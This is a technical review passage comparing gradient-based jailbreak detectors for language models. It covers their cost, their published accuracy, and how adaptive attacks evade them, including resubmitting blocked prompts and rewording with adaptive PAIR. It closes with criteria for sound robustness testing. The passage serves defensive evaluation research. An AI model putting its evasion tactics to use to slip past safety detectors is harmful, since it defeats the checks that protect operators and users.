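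Gradient Cuff stores no gradients or activations for a backward pass, but generating text also uses memory. Llama-2-7B keeps about 0.5 MB of attention data for every token in the prompt and reply. For 110 separate copies of a 500-token prompt with 50-token replies, this takes 32 GB. If copies of the same version of the prompt share its attention data, the total falls to about 6 GB.

### Why few operations can take a long time

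Generating a 50-token reply requires about 0.7 trillion operations. GradSafe's check requires 30 times as many, but it can take less time because the GPU can process all 500 prompt tokens together. To generate a reply, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token. An Nvidia A800, the GPU used in the original Gradient Cuff experiments, can read about 2 trillion bytes per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes about 7 milliseconds, and a 50-token reply takes at least 0.35 seconds. At half the A800's peak speed, GradSafe's check would take about 0.14 seconds.

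Batching helps with generation because the GPU can use each read of the weights for many replies. But it reduces the delay for one user more than it reduces the load on the server, because a batch of 110 replies to one suspicious prompt takes up GPU capacity that could have gone to other users.

An operator can hide part of a detector's delay by generating the reply while the check runs and holding it back until the check finishes. This works well for a fast check like GradSafe's, but it wastes the computation spent on the reply whenever the detector blocks the prompt, and both tasks compete for the same GPU.

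### Obstacles on a real server

Software for serving language models is usually built for forward passes only. It discards activations as soon as the next block has used them, and its fastest routines often have no backward version. An operator may therefore have to run a second copy of the model in training software, which takes another 14 GB of memory even before computing any gradients.

Many services also store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Software can still compute the weight gradient, which depends on errors and inputs, by converting each matrix back to higher precision as it goes, but ordinary serving software rarely supports this. Rounding the weights also changes the activations and errors, so a 16-bit copy is a slightly different model from the one that answers prompts. The operator should therefore build the reference and set the threshold on the compressed model.

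Gradient methods are also hard to use when servers process prompts in batches. Training software normally adds up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch, so the result can't be used to tell which prompt is an attack. Storing separate gradients for eight prompts would take 112 GB for full gradients or about 16 GB for selected slices. Token Highlighter avoids this problem because each token's embedding has its own gradient.

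All these methods need access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't run them. But Hu and colleagues point out that the model's developer could still use Gradient Cuff.

A customer without that access could compute gradients on a separate open model. GradSafe's check would take only 3 trillion operations on a model with 1 billion weights, but the score would reflect that small model's safety training and its understanding of the prompt. The small model might still recognise a harmful request when an attacker has tuned a suffix to fool the larger model, but it could miss a coded request that only the larger model can decode. In the GradCoo experiments, gradients from small models separated safe and unsafe prompts less well, so an operator would have to test the two models together.

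### The designers' own measurements

Hu and colleagues timed Gradient Cuff on Vicuna-7B with 110 calls per prompt. The refusal rates include prompts that the model itself refuses.

| Defence | Time (s) | Peak memory (GB) | Attacks refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 26.1 | 23.3 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 | 26.1 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 4.24 | 42.8 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
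| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 | 42.4 | 74.3 | 3.4 |

Gradient Cuff makes a user wait about 11 times as long as the undefended model does. Without batching, the wait could be closer to 110 times as long. The undefended model took 0.41 seconds, in which this GPU can generate about 60 tokens at most, so the experiment must have used short replies. A detector that waits for longer replies would be slower.

Prompts that fail the first check exit after 10 calls. On Llama-2, this took 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.42 seconds for a reply without the defense. The early exit saves time mainly on attacks, since about 99% of harmless prompts pass the first check and go on to the other 100 calls.

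Running a low-compute detector before Gradient Cuff would shorten the delay for ordinary users. If the detector sent only the most suspicious 10% of harmless prompts to Gradient Cuff, the average extra delay would fall from 4.2 seconds to about 0.4, but the system would miss every attack that the first detector let through. Another option is to use fewer model calls, since Gradient Cuff already beat SmoothLLM by a wide margin once each had more than 20 calls.

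In their later paper on Token Highlighter, Hu and colleagues ran Gradient Cuff with 50 calls and a larger step size. Attacks on Vicuna succeeded 40.8% of the time with Gradient Cuff and 14.2% with Token Highlighter. The paper's text gives 24.3% for Gradient Cuff, but the results for the six attacks average 40.8%. Gradient Cuff had a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate, at 73.8% against 69.8%.

Hu and colleagues timed Token Highlighter, which needs one extra forward and backward pass, on 25 AlpacaEval instructions. They describe it as the only defence they tested that combined a low attack success rate, a high win rate and a short running time.

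### Two outside comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine attack methods, using Nvidia H800 GPUs. GradSafe barely lowered the attack success rate from 23.7%, while Gradient Cuff reduced it to 14.8%. GuardReasoner, a separate model that reasons about a prompt before judging it, achieved the lowest rate, 13.5%. Gradient Cuff was the most effective guardrail against X-Teaming, although 64% of those attacks still succeeded.

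Gradient Cuff had the highest false positive rate of all the guardrails on AlpacaEval, at 8.3%. On OR-Bench's prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, the published scores imply false positive rates of about 10% for Gradient Cuff and 3% for GradSafe. The scores also imply that, averaged over harmless prompts, Gradient Cuff adds a delay of roughly 2 seconds and GradSafe 0.3 seconds. Harmless prompts matter most for a service. On attacks, a guardrail can appear to save time because blocking a prompt avoids generating a reply.

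Wang and colleagues combined attack success, detection, delay, memory and false positives into one score, weighting each equally. Gradient Cuff came fifth and GradSafe tenth. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first. It let 60% of attacks through but was fast and used little memory. The separate measurements are therefore more useful to operators, who can decide which ones matter to them.

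Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors with their own method, SelfGrader, on the same model, but they used six attacks and RTX A6000 GPUs. Their test is an independent evaluation of the gradient-based detectors but not of SelfGrader.

| Guardrail | Attacks let through (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Time (s) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 | 0.86 (reply only) | – |
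| GradSafe | 62.8 | 9.8 | 3.23 | 50.6 |
| Gradient Cuff | 7.7 | 2.4 | 39.76 | 1.8 |
| Token Highlighter | 7.5 | 3.3 | 27.78 | 29.3 |
| Perplexity filter | 93.7 | 9.5 | 0.20 | 21.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 40.7 | 2.7 | 10.28 | 1.1 |
| SelfGrader | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |

Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter stopped most attacks, but both had high false positive rates on several sets of harmless prompts. QGuard, another guardrail in the test, let no attacks through but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt, so a low attack pass rate means little without the false positive rate.

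### Where the figures disagree

The two comparisons share six attacks and agree closely on all but the multi-turn ActorAttack. The table gives the percentage of attacks let through.

| Guardrail | Five attacks, Wang | Five attacks, Zhang | ActorAttack, Wang | ActorAttack, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 54.9 | 55.5 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient Cuff | 9.9 | 9.1 | 64.8 | 0.3 |
| Prompt Guard | 48.8 | 48.8 | 99.5 | 0.0 |

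Prompt Guard is a fixed classifier that reads only text. It missed nearly every ActorAttack prompt in one study and caught all of them in the other, but its results on each of the other five attacks were the same in both. The ActorAttack text almost certainly differed between the studies, probably because the two groups formatted the conversations differently. Gradient Cuff's 0.3% result therefore doesn't show that it can detect multi-turn attacks, and its overall average in Zhang and colleagues' test is too favourable. With Wang and colleagues' figure for ActorAttack, the average would rise from 7.7% to 18.4%.

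Gradient Cuff's false positive rate of 8.3% is also well above the 2.2% and 3.4% that its designers reported. The harmless prompts were different and the model was newer, either of which could explain the gap. So could a threshold carried over from Llama-2 or Vicuna. Chance can't explain it, since a detector with a true rate of 5% would almost never flag 8.3% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

Running times vary the most between tests. Gradient Cuff took 4.59 seconds in its designers' test and 39.76 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' test, while it added about 2 seconds in Wang and colleagues' test. The H800 GPU is several times faster than the A6000, but that isn't enough to explain the roughly 20-fold difference between Wang and colleagues' result and Zhang and colleagues'. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the check took as long as generating 46 replies without the defense, compared with 11 in the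 designers' test, so Zhang and colleagues' software probably generated the replies used in the check in smaller batches.

Token Highlighter's 27.78 seconds can't come from its extra pass, because GradSafe computes a larger gradient in 3.23 seconds. Token Highlighter always generates a reply, and a reply of about 1,000 tokens would take that long on an A6000. The undefended time of 0.86 seconds is enough for only about 40 tokens. If the two measurements used different reply lengths, comparing them is a poor way to estimate how long it takes to find the influential tokens.

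Prompt Guard's reported times are another reason for caution. With 86 million parameters, it needs about an eightieth of the operations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues measured 10.28 seconds, while Wang and colleagues found a negligible delay. The longer time probably includes loading the model or other work that a running service wouldn't repeat for each prompt.

GradSafe's memory use depends on the software too. Wang and colleagues' scores imply about 33 GB, the size of two full 16-bit gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues' test used 50.6 GB, about the size of three such gradients and more than the 48 GB on a single A6000. Spreading the work over several GPUs may have slowed GradSafe down. A version that kept only the selected slices would need far less memory, but neither group reports testing one.

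### What a backward pass has to earn

The perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text, is a useful baseline because it needs only one forward pass. In the Gradient Cuff paper's test on Vicuna, the filter added 0.03 seconds, compared with 4.18 seconds for Gradient Cuff, which makes more model calls. The filter stopped every GCG prompt, while Gradient Cuff stopped 89%, but Gradient Cuff did better on the other five attacks. The filter failed on fluent attacks, refusing only 1.4% of AutoDAN prompts and 18% of TAP prompts, compared with 49% and 57% for Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff also refused every Base64 prompt, compared with 43% for the filter, and refused more of the PAIR and translated prompts.

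The baseline filter's threshold also needs to be set carefully. In the two outside comparisons, a perplexity filter let 62% of GCG prompts through. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, while Hu and colleagues set it to reject about 5% of harmless prompts.

SelfGrader is a stronger baseline that doesn't use gradients. It asks the protected model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100. Instead of generating an answer, it averages the 101 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It then uses a second forward pass to grade how benign the prompt is. If the malicious average is 80 and the benign average is 30, the final score is (80 + 100 − 30)/2 = 75, and SelfGrader blocks the prompt because the score is above 50. For a 500-token prompt, the two passes take 14 trillion operations,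 plus those needed to process the instructions and graded examples.

With both grades, SelfGrader flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts and let 2.5% of attacks through. Using only the malicious grade would halve the number of passes, but SelfGrader then flagged 29.3% of harmless prompts. Removing the graded examples did more harm, letting 70.3% of attacks through. An operator with a different safety policy would therefore have to write and test new examples.

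On this evidence, GradSafe's backward pass wasn't worth computing on Llama-3. GradSafe took four times as long as SelfGrader and missed 25 times as many attacks. The linear probe described earlier, which needs only one forward pass, also matched or beat GradSafe on three of four models when both had the same false positive rate.

Computing a gradient could still be worthwhile if it catches attacks that forward passes miss, as GradSafe did with SAA prompts on Llama-2. To test this, an operator could compare a forward-only detector with the same detector plus a gradient-based one, tuning both set-ups to the same overall false positive rate. The operator could then weigh the extra attacks caught by the combination against the additional 14 trillion operations per prompt.

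## Testing against attackers who know the detector

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from prompts written to get past the model's safety training, not the detector. Once a service deploys a detector, attackers have a reason to change their prompts until the detector no longer flags them. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to evade the detector.

Results on fixed test prompts can mislead even when the attacker doesn't know the detector. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models built to classify unsafe text. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target, have defeated many defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new detectors for malicious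 instructions, reports that one group got past eight published defences more than half the time, and another got past twelve more than 90% of the time. It also reports that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is usually not measurably harder to evade.

### What the attacker knows

A robustness claim means little unless it states what the attacker knows. Three cases cover most tests:

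- **No knowledge of the detector.** The attacker aims only at the model. Crescendo's low GradSafe scores in Sheta and Masoudi's study belong here, so they are not evidence about adaptive attacks.
- **Pass-or-block feedback.** The attacker submits prompts and sees whether the service answers. Any user can do this.
- **Full access.** The attacker has the model's weights, the detector's code, its threshold and its reference prompts. This is realistic if the protected model is open and the operator uses published reference prompts.

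An attacker with full access can do everything a less informed attacker can. A detector's success rate against this attacker is therefore no higher than its lowest rate against less informed attackers.

Operators partly control how much feedback attackers get. Showing a blocked user the detector's score, or the tokens that Token Highlighter selected, reveals more than a plain refusal. Wang and colleagues warn that making guardrails more interpretable may create new ways to attack them.

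The word "adaptive" has more than one meaning. In the SelfGrader paper, Zhang and colleagues apply it to TAP and other attacks that use feedback from the target model. If the detector is off while such an attack runs, the prompts adapt to the model but not to the detector.

### Why some scores are easier to lower

GradSafe's score is a differentiable function of the prompt's embeddings and the model's weights, so an attacker who can compute the score can also calculate which changes to the embeddings would lower it. This calculation is only a rough guide because real prompts are made of discrete tokens. Attacks on the models themselves have the same limitation, but they often succeed anyway.

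Keeping the reference prompts secret may not protect the detector much. GradSafe performed similarly with different sets of five unsafe references, so an attacker's copy built from other prompts might give similar scores.

Gradient Cuff's score is harder to optimise against because it comes from counting refusals in randomly sampled replies. A small change to the prompt often leaves the count unchanged, and random sampling can shift the count by more than the edit does. A single estimate from ten replies is often too rough to show a real improvement of 0.05, and each full measurement takes 110 replies. These obstacles make an attack harder but don't rule it out, since an attacker can ignore the score and keep rewriting a prompt until one version passes.

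An attacker can also exploit a detector's randomness by resubmitting the same prompt. If the detector blocks a prompt 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent submissions will get through. Operators should therefore measure detection over repeated attempts as well as single ones, and limit how often a user can resubmit a blocked prompt.

An attacker's prompt must get both a low score from the detector and a harmful reply from the model. How strongly these two goals conflict depends on the detector. To pass Gradient Cuff, a prompt must make the model comply with the original text and with nearly all the shifted copies, which is harder than getting one answer. With GradSafe, the goals may support each other. Its score seems to rise partly because the model is about to refuse, so a prompt that makes the model more willing to comply may also score lower.

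### Adaptive tests of Gradient Cuff

Hu and colleagues built adaptive versions of three attacks and ran them against Gradient Cuff with a target false positive rate of 5%. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, including those the model itself refused.

| Model | Attack | Ordinary version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PAIR | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TAP | 95.0 | 89.8 |
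| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 69.4 | 35.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | TAP | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 89.2 | 88.0 |

With 100 prompts per attack, chance could explain every change except the one for PAIR on Vicuna, where the refusal rate roughly halved and the share of prompts that got through rose from 31% to 64%. Gradient Cuff still did better than the other defences in the comparison, but its lead over the better of SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter shrank from 45 percentage points to 16. The paper's relative figures imply that SmoothLLM refused 18.6% of the adaptive PAIR prompts and the perplexity filter refused 19.6%.

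Adaptive PAIR needs only the protected model's replies, while adaptive GCG needs the model's weights and the details of Gradient Cuff. Yet on Vicuna, Gradient Cuff refused 88.0% of adaptive GCG prompts and only 35.6% of adaptive PAIR prompts. An attacker with full access could also run adaptive PAIR, so Gradient Cuff's refusal rate on Vicuna under full access is at most 35.6%.

It is unclear why adaptive TAP had so little effect on the same model. Both programs write readable prompts and use the replies to improve them, so readability alone can't explain the difference. One may have searched more thoroughly than the other.

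The gradient norms show that adaptive GCG did have some effect.

| Model | Threshold | Ordinary GCG, 25th percentile | Adaptive GCG, 25th percentile | Ordinary GCG, median | Adaptive GCG, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 429 | 862 | 693 | 1,013 | 930 |
| Vicuna | 131 | 558 | 375 | 876 | 636 |

On Vicuna, the median fell sharply, from the equivalent of about 7.5 flipped copies out of ten to about four, but half a flipped copy is enough to exceed the threshold on this model. At least three-quarters of the adaptive prompts stayed above the threshold on both models.

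### A robust detector or a weak attack?

Hu and colleagues explain that adaptive GCG failed because it could not push the norm below the threshold. This could mean that few jailbreak prompts have a norm that low, or that the attack was bad at finding them. They also note that adaptive GCG is much harder to get to converge than ordinary GCG, which supports the second explanation. If a search stops before converging, its failure is weak evidence of what a longer or better search would find.

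The PAIR result shows that many requests can be reworded to evade Gradient Cuff on Vicuna. Not all of the evading prompts are successful jailbreaks, because refusals are counted using a list of phrases. In the ordinary tests, GPT-4 judged about half of the attacks that got past Gradient Cuff on Vicuna to be real jailbreaks. If the same share applied here, roughly a third of all the adaptive PAIR prompts would have obtained a harmful reply.

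The same ambiguity appears in newer work on detectors that don't read gradients. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports an attack on 20 prompts that lowered the average score from 3.681 to 3.675. The detection threshold was 0, and the detector flagged all 20 prompts both before and after the attack. This could mean that the detector is very robust or that the attack is ineffective. Researchers can test which is true by gradually loosening the limits on how much the attack can change the input. If it still fails when it can change almost everything, the attack is probably broken. The sample is also small, since a detector that misses 14% of such prompts would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

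A defence for models that read images provides a better example of reporting. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports attack success rates on 100 examples: 79% without the defence, 12% with the defence against an attacker unaware of it, and 14%, 6% and 12% against three versions of an attack with full access to it. These figures show that the original attack worked and that the defence stopped most of it. The 6% result is a warning sign, because an attacker with full access could always reuse the unaware attack and get 12%, so that version made poor use of its access.

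### Adaptive tests of Token Highlighter

In the Token Highlighter paper, Hu and colleagues tested the method against adaptive versions of GCG and TAP, again with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The attack must keep working after Token Highlighter has shrunk the most influential tokens, because the method has no score to evade.

On Vicuna, the adaptive version of GCG succeeded about 24% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary version and 87% without a defence. Adapting the attack therefore produced about 70% more successes, though Hu and colleagues call the increase minor. With 100 prompts, the true increase could be between almost nothing and about 20 percentage points. Adaptive TAP raised the success rate from 38% to 42%, which chance could easily explain.

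On Llama-2, the increases were 2 points for GCG and 1 point for TAP. The TAP result is almost no evidence about the defence, because ordinary TAP had failed on all 100 prompts even with no defence in place. Hu and colleagues did not test an adaptive version of PAIR, the attack that succeeded most often against Gradient Cuff.

### GradSafe under attack

Xie and colleagues did not test GradSafe against adaptive attacks. They acknowledged that releasing the detector could help people develop such attacks, but said the detector could be improved in several ways.

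Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested GradSafe in the 2026 study that introduced MTK, their activation-based detector. At every layer, MTK ranks its harmless and harmful reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of these averages across the layers. They expect a jailbreak prompt to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, and an ordinary prompt to stay close to harmless ones throughout.

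The researchers gave the attacker full access and adapted GCG separately to each detector. They used 200 harmless prompts to set the thresholds, with a target false positive rate of 5%. They then tested the detectors on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF are other detectors that read activations. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Llama-2, attacks that worked on the model | Llama-2, attacks flagged | Vicuna, attacks that worked on the model | Vicuna, attacks flagged |
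|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 57 | 12 | 81 | 0 |
| HiddenDetect | 81 | 4 | 90 | 0 |
| SaP | 62 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| HSF | 67 | 28 | 90 | 0 |
| MTK | 72 | 76 | 88 | 85 |

On Llama-2, the adaptive attack clearly defeated GradSafe, which had flagged 71% of ordinary GCG prompts at a similar false positive rate. The result on Vicuna is less informative because GradSafe already detected ordinary GCG prompts poorly there, with a ROC-AUC of only 0.601. The attacks still worked on both models, so they did not evade GradSafe by becoming harmless.

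Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of prompts the detector missed. For GradSafe on Llama-2, this gives 0.57 × 0.88 = 50%. The formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to flag attacks that work and attacks that fail, which was not true of GradSafe in the SelfGrader test. But GradSafe fails even without this assumption, because if 57 of 100 attacks work and the detector flags 12, between 45 and 57 attacks both work and evade the detector.

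The formula matters more for MTK. On Llama-2 it gives 17%, but the true figure could be from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna it gives 13%, but the true figure could be from 3% to 15%. Even the upper limits are far below GradSafe's results.

But the attack on MTK was less direct. MTK's ranks don't change smoothly with the input, so the researchers could attack it only through substitute measures. For each detector, they also reported the version of the attack that worked most often on the model, which may not be the version that most often both worked and escaped detection. In another version of the attack on MTK, 38% of prompts worked and the detector flagged 52% of all prompts, so as many as 38% could have both worked and escaped detection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may break MTK. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Llama-3, SAA prompts got past MTK even though nobody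 had adapted them to it.

The study did not run adaptive attacks on Gradient Cuff or SafeQuant.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Lowering a detector's threshold could catch more adaptive attacks, but it would also flag more harmless prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the detectors on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that contain alarming words. GradSafe flagged 9% of them, compared with 4% of ordinary prompts, at a threshold that still missed most adaptive attacks. Adding OR-Bench prompts to its harmless examples lowered the OR-Bench rate only to 8% and reduced detection of ordinary GCG attacks from 71% to 67%.

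MTK flagged 2% of the alarming prompts and caught 95% of ordinary GCG attacks. A quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, so they were similar to the alarming prompts in the test. SmoothLLM used no such examples, and it caught the same share of attacks and flagged 4% of the alarming prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check the prompt, caught 99% of attacks but flagged 55% of the alarming prompts.

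### What a convincing test contains

None of the adaptive tests described here meets all of the following conditions:

1. **A stated attacker.** The report should say whether the attacker sees only replies, sees scores or has full access. It should include weaker attackers too, since adaptive PAIR did more damage on Vicuna than an attack with full access.
2. **A fixed false positive rate.** The researchers should set the threshold on harmless traffic before running the attack and leave it unchanged. They should also report false positives on separate harmless prompts, including alarming ones.
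3. **Success judged by harmful output.** Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows it and a judge finds the output harmful. Researchers should count the prompts that meet both conditions instead of multiplying two averages.
4. **Several attack methods and budgets.** The methods should include suffixes, fluent rewriting and multi-turn conversations. If the success rate is still rising at the largest number of attempts, the test has stopped too early.
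5. **A check with the detector switched off.** Suppose 10% of adaptive attacks succeed with the detector on. If 80% succeed with it off, the detector is stopping most of them. If only 12% do, the changes made to evade the detector have ruined the attack, and the low success rate says little about the detector.
6. **Enough prompts.** With 100 prompts, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving that margin takes about 400 prompts.
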